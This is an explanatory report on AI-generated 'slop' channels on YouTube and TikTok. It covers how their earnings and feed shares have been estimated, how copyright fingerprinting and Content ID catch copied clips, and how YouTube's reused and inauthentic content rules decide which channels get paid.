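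The *AI Slop Report*, published in November 2025 by the video-editing software company Kapwing, is the most widely quoted attempt to add up what such channels earn. Kapwing's researchers took the top 100 trending channels in each country from Playboard, a site that ranks channels, and picked out the AI slop channels by hand. They then looked up each one's views, subscribers and estimated annual revenue on Social Blade, which publishes statistics about social media accounts. The data date from October 2025.

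Dömös (2026), in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat*, reports that 278 of the 15,000 channels on the lists, just under 2%, published only AI-generated videos. Together, the 278 channels had more than 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and estimated revenue of $117 million a year.

That averages about $420,000 per channel, but a few very large channels earn a disproportionate share. Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost, the Indian monkey channel, earned $4.25 million a year from about 2.07 billion views, and that Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel that shows cute pets defeating wild animals, earned just over $4 million. Together, the two channels account for 7% of the total.

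Pakistan had 20 slop channels in its top 100 and Spain had only eight, but Spain's had more subscribers in total than those of any other country, at 20.22 million. This was largely because of one channel on which Jesus answers quiz questions to defeat opponents such as Satan and the Grinch. South Korea's 11 channels had the most views, at 8.45 billion.

All of the revenue figures are estimates. Social Blade doesn't have access to a channel's payments, so it multiplies the channel's annual views by a range of possible rates, and Kapwing used the midpoint of each result. This method can't show whether a channel belongs to the Partner Program, and Kapwing says only that such channels may be making millions "if they're monetizing their views". The estimates also don't subtract production costs or include income from product links, such as the link to an online retailer on Three Minutes Wisdom's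 page.

The $117 million in revenue and the 63 billion views don't show what advertisers pay, because Social Blade estimated the revenue by assuming a rate per 1,000 views. Dividing the revenue by the views doesn't recover that rate either, because the revenue is for one year and the views include everything since each channel began. The result is $1.86 per 1,000 views, but if only half of the views came in the past year, the rate would be about $3.70.

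Kapwing says that most of the top earners' videos were only a few months old, so their lifetime and annual views should be similar. Dividing revenue by views for both Bandar Apna Dost and Three Minutes Wisdom suggests that the assumed rate was about $2 per 1,000 views, at least ten times TheWrap's average for Shorts. If Bandar Apna Dost's 2.07 billion views came mainly from Shorts, they would be worth less than about $414,000 at TheWrap's average, not the $4.25 million Kapwing estimated. Kapwing's estimates are therefore probably much too high for channels that rely on short videos.

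Other organisations have repeated these estimates in ways that make them look like independent findings. *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, found that top slop channels aimed at children earned over $4.25 million a year. The amount matches Kapwing's estimate for Bandar Apna Dost alone, which suggests that Fairplay took the figure from Kapwing.

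Even $117 million is only about 0.2% of YouTube's annual revenue, which is about $60 billion according to Huxiu's *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Forbes article. But Kapwing counted only channels that were already popular, so the true number of AI channels must be far higher. The smallest channels in DFRLab's war-news network, for example, would have ranked far below a national top 100. If Kapwing counted only wholly AI-generated channels, its total also excludes channels that mix AI narration with real footage.

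Kapwing has a commercial interest in publicity, and a striking number attracts news coverage. But it has no obvious interest in making AI video look bad, and its report praises some artists who use AI. The study's main weaknesses are its assumed revenue rates and its reliance on lists of successful channels. It also covers only one point in time, and by early 2026 YouTube had removed 16 of the biggest channels on the list.

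Kapwing's report quotes a Guardian analysis of July 2025 figures, which found that nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing YouTube channels showed only AI-generated content. That share is about five times Kapwing's 2%, but the two figures are compatible because a list of fast-growing channels favours newcomers, and a new AI channel can grow very quickly when one format catches on. Some of that growth may not last.

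### What appears in a feed

To see how often people encounter these videos, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts YouTube showed it. The first 16 contained no slop. Of the 500, 104 (21%) were AI-generated and 165 (33%) were "brainrot", Kapwing's term for nonsensical, compulsive, low-quality video that is often made with AI. The two groups overlap, so their percentages can't be added together.

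Several publications reported Kapwing's finding as if it described all of YouTube. Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reported that 20% of YouTube videos were AI slop, and TheWrap wrote that slop made up between 21% and 33% of YouTube. Kapwing tested only one new account, and only on Shorts. Its 500 videos were not a random sample, because YouTube chooses later videos partly according to how the viewer responded to earlier ones. A viewer who lingered on an AI-generated cat video, for example, might have been shown more of them. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 3.6 percentage points either way, therefore doesn't apply.

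YouTube objected to the test, calling the report isolated and unverified. A spokesperson said that new users receive a wide variety of videos to help them discover their interests, after which their recommendations change. Forbes, whose article Huxiu reprinted, then repeated the test on a long-used account. Of 200 consecutive Shorts, 35 (17.5%) were AI-generated. One account is limited evidence, but the result makes it less likely that Kapwing's figure was due only to using a new account.

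The share may be higher for children. Over several weeks, reporters at The New York Times watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. The reporters checked every video by hand for YouTube's labels and visual errors, and also used an AI detector. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos, but The Star's reprint gives a percentage only for that session, which may have had a higher share than was typical.

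These sessions mostly covered Shorts on the main YouTube service. YouTube told Gioino that on YouTube Kids, its app for children, it limits AI-generated material to a small set of high-quality channels. But the reporters found three hyperrealistic AI videos there, which YouTube removed after the reporters asked about them.

The highest figure comes from TikTok. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* repeated the new-account test in May 2026 and classified 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as AI slop, although one of the report's headings gives the figure as one in three. Kapwing then examined 10,742 featured videos under popular tags in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category, 35% in science and education, and 33.8% in health, but less than 2% in fitness, music and fashion. Under the tag #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop.

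The differences between categories make sense given how the videos are made. A cartoon or an explanation of what happens when someone eats a lemon needs pictures and a voice, which software can supply. Fashion and fitness videos usually depend on a particular person wearing or doing something, so a farm has less to gain from automating them. However, Kapwing's figures cover only the featured videos on each tag's page, not everything people upload or watch in that category.

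Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that AI-generated videos made up 24% of the misinformation and disinformation its researchers identified on TikTok. Because this figure covers only false or misleading posts, it doesn't show what share of TikTok is AI-made or what share of AI videos are false. No academic study appears to have measured what share of all viewing on YouTube or TikTok goes to AI-made videos.

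### Why the shares differ

Most of the gap between 2% and 59% comes from what the researchers counted.

| What the researchers counted | When | AI-made share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 YouTube channels in each country | October 2025 | Just under 2% |
| Fastest-growing YouTube channels worldwide | July 2025 | Nearly 10% |
| 200 Shorts on a long-used account | 2026 | 17.5% |
| First 500 Shorts on a new account | October 2025 | 21% |
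| Misinformation found on TikTok | Early 2026 | 24% |
| Shorts in one session after a children's video | Early 2026 | Over 40% |
| Featured TikToks under children's tags | May 2026 | 57.4% |
| First 500 TikToks on a new account | May 2026 | 59% |

Counting channels gives a channel that uploads once a month the same weight as one that uploads ten times a day. Counting uploads would give farms much more weight, but none of these studies drew a random sample of uploads. That would be difficult for an outsider, since YouTube holds about 29 billion videos, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia cited in Huxiu's article. AI-made videos' share of uploads can also be very different from their share of views. Suppose 50 of 100 new videos are AI-made and get 100 views each, while the other 50 get 1,900 each. The AI-made videos would account for 50% of uploads but only 5% of views.

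The feed tests count every video in a feed equally, whether the viewer skips it after one second or watches it to the end. Views have a similar limitation, because a six-hour history documentary that plays in full while someone sleeps adds one view, the same as a 30-second Short. Views from different periods may not be comparable either, because YouTube announced in 2026 that it would change how it counts them (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*).

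The choice of account also affects the results. A new account has no history, so the platform relies more on what is popular with a broad audience and on the user's location and language. An established account gets recommendations based on what its owner has watched, so a parent who lets a toddler use the phone will get a very different feed from someone who watches only football. Each of these tests used one account or a few, but researchers would need data from many real users in several countries to estimate what the public sees.

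Definitions also vary. The Guardian counted a channel only if all its content was AI-generated, while New York Times reporters counted any video that appeared to have AI-generated visuals. In its TikTok report, Kapwing included low-quality compilations of clips if their scripts and narration were clearly AI-generated, even if the pictures were real. Its earlier YouTube report doesn't state such a rule, so it's hard to know how much of the difference between 21% on YouTube and 59% on TikTok reflects the platforms themselves. The TikTok test also took place seven months later, after AI video tools had improved.

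People classified most of these videos by eye. People checking this way will miss convincing AI videos and may mistake heavily filtered human ones for AI. They will probably miss more as AI tools improve, so a falling share in a future test wouldn't necessarily mean that there were fewer AI videos.

### The missing count of reuploads

These figures leave out almost all plain reuploads. Kapwing counts a stolen clip with no AI in it as human-made, so the 79% of Shorts it didn't classify as AI-generated could include any number of reuploads. Its TikTok definition covers some borrowed footage, but only with an AI-generated script and voice, and the report doesn't give a separate number for those videos.

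No one appears to have published an estimate of what share of videos or views on any of these platforms comes from plain reuploads. Reuploads would be harder to count than AI videos, because a copied clip looks exactly like the original, while a viewer can sometimes recognise an AI video from errors such as a horse with two arms and four legs. To identify a reupload, a researcher has to find the earlier upload, work out who made it and check whether the second account had permission, as a paid clipper would.

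The economics suggest that there could be many. Copying a finished video costs even less than generating one, so *c* is close to zero, and a reuploader can choose clips that are already popular, which raises *p*. At an RPM of 10 cents, a copied clip that cost five cents to prepare would pay for itself after 500 views. The main risk is that the platform recognises the copy and withholds the money or passes it to the rights holder.

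## How well does copyright matching catch copied clips?

A platform recognises a copied clip by comparing its fingerprint, a short numerical summary of the sound or picture, with the fingerprints of works that rights holders have registered. Many copies still go unpunished, often for reasons that have little to do with the technology. The owner may not have registered the original, or may choose to collect the advertising money instead of removing the video.

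### From a frame to a match

The software first takes samples of the soundtrack and the pictures, for example one frame per second, and reduces each sample to a short code. In one simple scheme for pictures, it shrinks the frame to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The resulting 64-bit code barely changes when someone compresses or resizes the video. For sound, *Do You See What I See?* (2022) describes Echoprint, an open-source system that finds beat-like moments in a recording and makes codes from the timing between them.

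Two codes made from the same picture may differ in a few bits, so the software searches its library for near matches as well as exact ones. It then checks that the matches line up over time. If second 40 of an upload matches second 310 of a film, second 41 should match second 311.

Simple arithmetic explains the last step. Suppose the codes of unrelated frames were as random as 64 coin tosses. Two of them would differ in about 32 bits on average. The chance that they differ in 10 bits or fewer is

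[C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,10)] ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁸

or about 1 in 100 million, where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. A limit of 10 bits therefore looks very safe for a single comparison, but a large platform makes an enormous number of comparisons. YouTube receives an average of 20 million videos a day, a figure cited by Biswas and Cann (2026), in *Contrastive learning for video reuse detection*. If each lasted one minute and the software sampled one frame per second, there would be 1.2 billion new codes a day. A library of 100 million reference frames would hold about 28,000 hours of film and television at the same sampling rate. Comparing every new code with every reference code would produce these false matches:

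| Frames in a row that must match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 billion a day |
| 2 | 12 a day |
| 3 | One in about 23,000 years |

Real frames are less random than coin tosses. Neighbouring frames usually belong to the same shot, so a second matching frame adds much less evidence than the table implies. Unrelated videos also share black screens, title cards and presenters in front of plain backgrounds. Working systems therefore look for matches across longer stretches of video.

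Researchers use this method to keep test videos out of the training data for AI models. The filter in *VideoKR* (2026) takes one 64-bit code per second and compares 20-second windows. It counts two windows as a match if at least 70% of their frames differ in 30 bits or fewer. The 30-bit limit is loose, since about 35% of random pairs of codes would meet it, but only about one in 600 pairs of windows with random codes would have the required 14 matching frames out of 20. *Pixelis* (2026) also requires 70% of aligned frames to match, but sets the limit at 8 bits, with other measures of visual similarity as an alternative. A false match in these projects removes one training video, while on YouTube it can cost a creator the income from a video, so a platform has more reason to be strict.

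### Accuracy in recent tests

Altered copies are harder to match, and the measured accuracy depends on whether the software only has to rank possible originals or also has to decide whether any of them is a match. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) compared several methods on altered clips. Two methods that describe each frame with a neural network ranked the right original first for 95.8% and 94.7% of the clips. A platform also has to decide whether the top result is a match, because many uploads copy nothing in its library. With a threshold intended to wrongly match only 1% of unrelated clips, the same two methods detected 54.3% and 54.7% of the copies. These methods average the descriptions of all the frames in a clip, and different clips from the same film have similar averages, so the threshold has to be high to avoid matching them to each other.

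A simpler 64-bit code detected about 62%. Its threshold was also set for a 1% false-match rate, but the rate on new clips was about 6% (margin of error 0 to 16%). The test was too small to show which method is best.

Biswas and Cann reduced the number of comparisons. They trained a neural network to detect whether two pictures are similar, then used it to keep only frames that looked different from every frame already kept. This left fewer than 10% of the frames on average and cut the comparisons between two videos to about 1% of the original number. They tested the method on 125 compilations made from 125 stock clips. Each compilation contained ten-second extracts from six clips, and the software had to identify which clips the extracts came from.

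The software's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of present clips it found and the share of absent clips it correctly ruled out, was above 0.95. It found almost all the clips that were present, so most of its errors were false matches. If it found all six, a score of 0.95 would still allow it to wrongly match about 12 of the other 119 clips. That is manageable in a library of 125 clips, but the same error rate in a library of a million would produce 100,000 false matches for every upload.

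TikTok has tested a newer system on its own service. *MatchLM2Lite* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares the pictures, sound and text of two videos together and scores whether one reproduces the other. Trained annotators labeled the examples by judging whether the second video added enough original value. TikTok keeps the full criteria secret so that people can't design videos to evade them.

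Fan and colleagues trained a large model, then a much smaller one to imitate it. The large model beat TikTok's previous system by 8.57 points on the F1 score, which combines the share of copies found with the share of alarms that are correct. The small model beat that system by 6.55 points and needed 1/35 as much computing as the large one. It handles more than 3,000 requests a second and returns a result within 30 seconds. In a live test, it reduced the rate at which people viewed reproduced videos by 2.5% without reducing engagement. That is a modest improvement on the earlier system, and we can't tell from it how many copies still get through.

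Even crude matching can find many duplicates. *ClimateVID* (2026) compared codes for the first and last non-black frames of 129,955 social media videos about climate and classed 51,505 of them, or 39.6%, as duplicates. The figure can't be applied to whole platforms, because the collection covers one subject. The duplicates also include authorised reposts, and the researchers treated the first copy they encountered as the original.

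### Who may use the rights tools?

YouTube launched its matching system, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over copyright infringement. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. A rights holder supplies reference files and chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, track their viewing figures or take their advertising revenue. The choice can vary by country. YouTube scans every upload and applies the choice automatically. For music, it looks first for the same recording and then for the same melody, which lets it recognise cover versions.

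YouTube reserves Content ID for copyright owners with "the most complex copyright management needs", such as film studios and record labels. These owners must hold exclusive rights to a large body of material that people often upload. Smaller owners can hire an intermediary that has access to it, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

The Copyright Match Tool also finds copies automatically, but its users can only review them and ask YouTube to remove them. In its report for late 2022, YouTube said the tool was open to channels that belonged to the Partner Program or had a short history of takedown requests. More than 2.5 million channels had access. Anyone else can report a specific video through a public webform.

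Meta's Rights Manager, which covers Facebook and Instagram, has a similar design to Content ID.

| Tool | Who may use it | What the claimant can choose |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube webform | Any copyright owner | Removal of a specific video |
| Copyright Match Tool | Partner Program members and owners with past takedown requests | Removal of copies the tool finds |
| Content ID | Approved large owners, or others through an intermediary | Block, track or take the revenue |
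| Meta's Rights Manager | Owners whose application Meta approves | Block, monitor or, where available, take advertising earnings |

A removal request is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. The law protects a platform from paying damages for its users' infringements if it acts on valid notices and has a policy for repeat infringers. European Union law requires more of large platforms, including best efforts to obtain licences and to prevent removed material from being uploaded again. When YouTube accepts a notice, it removes the video and gives the channel a copyright strike. An uploader who believes the notice is wrong can send a counter-notice, and the claimant must then go to court to keep the video offline.

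A Content ID claim usually costs the uploader only the income from one video. A takedown is more serious because it brings a strike, and three active strikes can end a channel. An operator who publishes hundreds of cheap videos can therefore withstand many claims but only a few takedowns.

### Claims and disputes in 2025

Rights holders made 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest copyright transparency report. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Only 4,454 owners used Content ID, making about 560,000 claims each on average, while 173,338 used the Copyright Match Tool and 295,531 used the webform.

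Automated detection accounted for more than 99% of Content ID claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. In 2025, copyright owners chose to take the revenue in over 90% of claims. By December 2024, YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion through Content ID.

At 20 million uploads a day, 2.5 billion claims would be about one for every three uploads. YouTube's *Transparency Report* notes that a single video can receive several claims, so the share of videos affected must be lower.

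Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of the disputes. A rights holder has 30 days to respond to a dispute. If it rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal, and the rights holder then has seven days to drop the claim or file a takedown notice. YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue until the dispute is settled. Uploaders won 75% of appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue to pursue the claim further, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

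These figures don't measure how many claims are wrong. Some uploaders with a good case don't dispute a claim because only a few dollars are at stake or because they don't want to risk a strike. But an uploader can also win a dispute just because the rights holder never replied. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which the rights holder released eight and let the deadline pass on the other 21.

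Arnórsson and colleagues also tested Content ID by uploading 15,740 private videos with blank pictures and known music. They used 30-second extracts from 4,000 copyrighted recordings, and Content ID claimed 54.65% of them. When it made a claim, it named the right work 97.9% of the time. The researchers conclude that most of the misses came from gaps in Content ID's library rather than failures of the matching technology.

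In the test, Content ID also wrongly claimed 45.4% of 790 classical recordings. YouTube's rules exclude these recordings from claims because the compositions are out of copyright and the performers allow free reuse. The claims usually named the right composition but always the wrong recording. Some claimants had also entered false information. One claimed rights to a piece by Joseph Haydn that it had labelled as the work of Béla Bartók, who died in 1945.

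The researchers made these classical and copyrighted uploads in late 2023 and tested only music, so the results may not apply to film clips or creators' own videos. In all three cases, though, Content ID can't claim a copy of something that isn't in its library.

### Screen Culture and KH Studio

Film studios are among the copyright owners that Content ID serves best, but they don't always use it to remove copies. Fake trailers from Screen Culture and KH Studio included shots from the real trailers for films such as *Superman* and *Jurassic World: Rebirth*. In March 2025, Deadline, an entertainment trade publication, reported that Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Sony Pictures had left such videos online and taken the advertising revenue. Tubefilter's *Hollywood studios were claiming AdSense revenue from YouTube’s deluge of AI slop* assumes that Content ID had detected the real clips.

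None of the studios told Deadline why they had claimed the videos' revenue instead of having them removed, but a removal would have earned them nothing. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA called the practice a "race to the bottom" and said it expected the studios to enforce their rights against AI misuse. The claims redirected the money from particular videos but did not stop the channels from attracting viewers and subscribers.

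Two days after Deadline's report, YouTube removed both channels from the Partner Program. It cited its monetisation policies, which require creators to significantly change borrowed material and forbid them to mislead viewers or make repetitive videos solely to get views. KH Studio's founder objected to the word "misleading" and told Deadline that he had run the channel full-time for more than three years to explore creative possibilities, TechSpot reports. Screen Culture's founder, Nikhil P. Chaudhari, said most people knew that the trailers were fan-made and asked, "What's the harm?" Fewer people may have known than he thought, since one AI-generated *Superman* trailer had fooled French national television, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube Takes Action Against Fake AI-Generated Movie Trailers* (2025).

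In May, YouTube also stopped paying the founders' second channels, Screen Trailers and Royal Trailer. These channels had 33,000 and 53,000 subscribers, compared with 1.4 million for Screen Culture and 724,000 for KH Studio. YouTube said such suspensions apply to every channel the creator owns or operates.

KH Studio had already begun to replace "first trailer" with "concept trailer" in some descriptions. YouTube later restored both channels' payments, but it terminated the channels in December 2025 under its policies on spam and misleading metadata, a spokesperson told TheWrap (*YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*). A dormant sister channel, Screen Culture Plus, was still online with more than 28,000 subscribers. Other AI trailer channels, with audiences of up to six figures, also remained online, according to heise online.

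The terminations came about nine months after the first suspension, and neither measure depended on a studio's removal request. Tubefilter suspects that YouTube acts on AI slop mainly when someone draws attention to it. The timing of the first suspension is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Studios can get AI videos removed when they want to. A week before the terminations, Google took down dozens that featured Disney characters after Disney sent a legal demand.

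### Small creators

In the test by Arnórsson and colleagues, works from the three major record companies drew claims about 90% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for works from other labels. The gap was widest for obscure recordings. Part of it may be voluntary, since some independent labels may have decided that the expected revenue didn't justify an intermediary's fee.

An individual video maker can use the Copyright Match Tool to help remove a copy, but needs Content ID to take the copy's revenue. Each platform keeps its own library, so someone who publishes only on TikTok may have to search YouTube for copies themselves and report each one.

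If YouTube opened Content ID to everyone, a false claimant could take money from thousands of videos without reporting each one. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests made through the public webform in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, more than ten times the rate for the other tools. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest that YouTube could give smaller owners wider access to the detection technology while keeping stronger checks on who can block videos or take revenue. That would help creators find copies, but they would still depend on takedowns to act on them.

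### Fair use and permission

US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the new work, the nature of the original, how much of the original was used and the effect on its market. A fingerprint match provides evidence only about how much was used. A critic who plays 20 seconds of a film to discuss the editing and a content farm that reposts the same 20 seconds can therefore produce identical matches.

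According to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), current filters can't meaningfully account for copyright exceptions, and wrongful claims probably outnumber successful disputes. People couldn't judge every case by hand at YouTube's scale. Content ID in effect makes the claim first and leaves the uploader to raise fair use in a dispute.

A match doesn't show whether the uploader had permission. The software flags a paid clipper's video just as it would a stolen one, unless the owner has told the platform to exempt that account. Even with permission, the uploader may earn nothing because of YouTube's separate rule on reused content.

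### Remade ideas

Fingerprints are least useful when an operator uses AI to remake another video's idea. One account had an AI-generated person speak a real creator's exact words, so it copied the script but not the original pictures or voice. Content ID can recognise a melody in a new performance, but a spoken script has no melody to match.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CreaTrace*, tried to detect this kind of copying. Their software divides videos into events and compares how the stories develop and how they are filmed. It is designed to ignore differences in characters and scenery. They gathered 40 videos in ten groups that shared creative patterns, then tested how well several systems could locate the corresponding passages. A passage counted as found if it overlapped the correct one by at least 30%. By that measure, three existing copy-detection methods had F1 scores between 4%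 and 9%, while CreaTrace scored 53%.

Deciding whether two videos were related at all was harder. In a test with 40 related and 40 unrelated pairs, CreaTrace's results imply that it recognised 38 of the related pairs but also flagged 23 of the unrelated ones. Most pairs of videos on a platform are unrelated, so false alarms would outnumber correct matches. If one pair in 100 were related, more than 98% of the pairs it flagged would be unrelated.

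Even with better software, rights holders couldn't use copyright to remove every imitation, because copyright generally protects the way someone expresses an idea, such as the wording of a script, but not the idea or format itself. Anyone may make another video about a kitten in a pool of slime, even if the first one was popular. To act against a farm that turns one format into hundreds of new videos, a platform needs rules about mass production and ways to recognise related channels whose videos don't match.

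## Which channels does YouTube refuse to pay?

A channel can turn one kitten story into 300 slightly different videos without infringing anyone's copyright, but YouTube doesn't have to share advertising revenue with it. YouTube mainly uses two rules of its Partner Program to deny such channels revenue, and a channel has to satisfy both to be paid. The reused content rule covers where the material came from and what the channel added to it. The inauthentic content rule covers mass production and repetition, even if the channel made everything itself.

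### Borrowed material

YouTube will pay for borrowed material if viewers can tell there is a meaningful difference between the original and the new video. A film scene with rewritten dialogue and a new voiceover meets this standard, as do sports tournament replays in which the creator explains the winning moves. A reaction video qualifies if the creator comments on the original, but not if they mostly laugh or gasp.

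YouTube applies this rule even when the owner has given permission. It won't pay for collections of songs by different artists, promotion of other people's content, or unaltered extracts posted by a paid clipper. A channel that complies with the rule can still lose a video's income to a copyright claim.

YouTube applies the rule to the whole channel, so it may stop paying for every video if some break the rule or if reviewers can't clearly tell that the creator made them. Reviewers look for signs of how the creator took part, which is easy to show for someone who appears on camera, while makers of faceless channels can explain in the video what they added. YouTube also refuses to pay for content that other creators have uploaded many times. That makes sense as a measure against reuploaders, but it could also hurt the person who filmed a viral clip, because the copies don't show who posted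 it first.

### What reviewers look at

Reviewers can't watch every video on a large channel. YouTube says they may focus on its main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, the videos with the most watch time, and the titles, thumbnails and descriptions. They may also read the channel's "About" section. They check channels that apply to the programme and regularly recheck those already in it.

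This sample should cover most of a farm's income. If three of a farm's 300 videos get nearly all its views, a reviewer who watches only those three has seen most of what YouTube is paying for. But if all three are about a kitten, they can look like an ordinary series. A run of recent uploads, or a page of nearly identical thumbnails, is better evidence of mass production. The newest videos also matter when someone has bought an old channel and changed its subject, because the most viewed ones may date from the previous owner.

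YouTube forbids operators from building an audience with videos that break the rules and then deleting those videos before a review. It also forbids buying views or subscribers. It can terminate a channel for either practice or remove it from the programme.

Viewer complaints are not supposed to affect the decision. In an interview summarised in Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*, Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, said that reviews consider a channel's overall content and behaviour, regardless of how many times viewers or automated systems have flagged a video.

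### From "repetitious" to "inauthentic"

YouTube called mass-produced and repetitive video "repetitious content" until 15 July 2025, when it renamed the category "inauthentic content". It described the change as a minor update to a longstanding guideline. Tubefilter (2025) had reported early that month that YouTube was tightening enforcement against channels specialising in such videos.

PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* (2025) gives two examples that YouTube offered at the time: a channel that uploads many narrated stories with only superficial differences, and a channel whose slideshows all have the same narration. YouTube also said that creators could still use AI tools to improve their storytelling.

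The reports of a crackdown are compatible with YouTube's denial of a new rule, because a platform can apply an existing rule to more channels. In its log of policy changes, YouTube said it was updating the guidelines "to better identify" mass-produced and repetitious videos.

By June 2026, YouTube defined inauthentic content as videos that appeared to be made from a template, with little or no variation, or that were easy to replicate at scale. A channel complied if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed.

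### The July 2026 guidance

Halprin said in July 2026 that "inauthentic content" had not been a very useful term for creators trying to understand the rules. YouTube divided it into three categories:

- **Generic or repetitive content** looks as if it came from a template, or may feel repetitive after several videos in a row from the same channel.
- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content** relies on emotionally manipulative formulas, imitates existing formats so closely that the videos feel interchangeable, or aims to shock solely to get views.
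- **AI personas related to sensitive topics** are AI-generated characters that present themselves as human experts and give advice on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics.

Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), published on 13 July, originally said that YouTube had renamed the policy again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content". Tubefilter later removed that sentence and wrote that YouTube had reworked the guidance under its inauthentic content policy, though the article's opening line still mentioned a renaming.

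In a copy of YouTube's help page from 25 August 2026, the heading "Generic or Repetitive Content" had replaced "Inauthentic Content", and the other two categories had separate headings. The old name appeared only in the notice about July 2025. "Inauthentic content" is still a convenient name for all three categories together, and several trade publications use it that way.

YouTube changed the published wording of its rules in several places between June and August, but it says the rules themselves did not change. A spokesperson told Tubefilter that the update gave creators "more actionable feedback", and Halprin said he was not announcing "any kind of a new policy".

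| | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | Not mass-produced or repetitive | Not mass-produced, generic, repetitive or manipulative |
| Similar videos on one channel | Acceptable if their substance varies | Must vary and also have creative, educational or other value |
| Ease of replicating videos at scale | Counted against the channel | Not mentioned |
| Readings of other people's text, songs at an altered pitch | Inauthentic content | Reused content |
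| Distressing or deceptive videos | No section of their own | Separate section |
| AI "experts" | Not mentioned | Separate section |

The requirement that each video have some value gives reviewers more discretion, because two reviewers are more likely to disagree about value than about whether two videos are the same. In June, someone who made dull but clearly different videos could point to the differences, but in August YouTube could refuse the same channel because its videos offered too little.

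YouTube's removal of the phrase "easily replicable at scale" from its rules favours people who use AI well. A skilled team can now make up to 20 animated explainers a day, so almost anything it publishes is easy to replicate, however good. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) quotes Halprin as saying YouTube wants to encourage "a higher volume of high-quality content". He said it doesn't want "content farming" in the programme, where the same tools produce many similar videos with no narrative arc. The rules apply whether a creator uses AI, conventional computer graphics or neither.

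The new wording also covers some imitation that copyright doesn't. If an operator uses AI to remake a popular story with new characters, YouTube can now cite its rule against videos that imitate existing stories so closely that they feel interchangeable. Halprin's example was tutorials that repeat what is already all over the platform. Creators can still follow a trend if they add a personal perspective, so the rule won't help someone whose format a competitor has copied and improved.

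YouTube's claim that nothing changed is fairly convincing for off-putting videos. In June it already required creators to make videos for viewers' enjoyment or education rather than solely for views. In March it had also stopped placing advertisements on videos that show body parts or gore and characters, human or not, who look young and are in distress. Halprin explained the category by saying that viewers dislike such videos and may not return to the channel, "or maybe even the platform".

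The claim is less convincing for channels presented by AI-generated experts. A channel on which an AI doctor gave a different, well-researched talk every week would have complied with the standard on inauthentic content that YouTube published in June. Outsiders can't see YouTube's decisions, and YouTube has always said that its lists of examples are incomplete, so reviewers may already have been rejecting such channels. But a creator who read the June page carefully would have had no warning of this.

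### Five channels under the rules

Some types of channel match YouTube's examples almost exactly, while for others the outcome depends on a reviewer's opinion. The table applies the August 2026 wording to five imaginary channels.

| Channel | Likely outcome | What a reviewer must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Television clips with no narrative | Refused | Very little |
| Film clips with original criticism | Paid | Whether there is enough criticism |
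| AI-narrated slideshow | Uncertain | Whether the script is original, varied and worth hearing |
| AI animals in repeated peril | Refused | Whether the peril is exaggerated and dominates the channel |
| AI "doctor" giving advice | Refused | Whether a few such videos are enough |

YouTube's examples of reused content include moments from a favourite show edited together with little or no narrative. YouTube would refuse to pay a channel of such clips even if the broadcaster had given permission. The channel's best chance of being paid would be to transform the footage, because YouTube will pay for videos with visual and audio effects that amount to substantive editing and are unique to the channel. Adding a border and some captions probably wouldn't be enough.

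YouTube explicitly allows film clips in a critical review. It doesn't say how much criticism a review needs, so a channel that played ten minutes of a film after two sentences of opinion would risk being refused payment. A content farm that had a language model write hundreds of reviews to the same outline could satisfy the rule on reused content and still be refused payment because the reviews are generic.

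YouTube won't pay for slideshows that have minimal or no narrative, commentary or educational value, or for channels that only read out websites or news feeds. An AI voice doesn't disqualify a video. A slideshow that uses AI pictures and narration to present the creator's own research, with a new subject in each video, should qualify.

Many channels fall in between, such as Adavia Davis's "Boring History". A reviewer might see its videos as distinct educational films or as a template without the creator's "original, authentic insights". YouTube's wording supports either decision, and a channel's income of thousands of dollars a month could depend on which one the reviewer makes.

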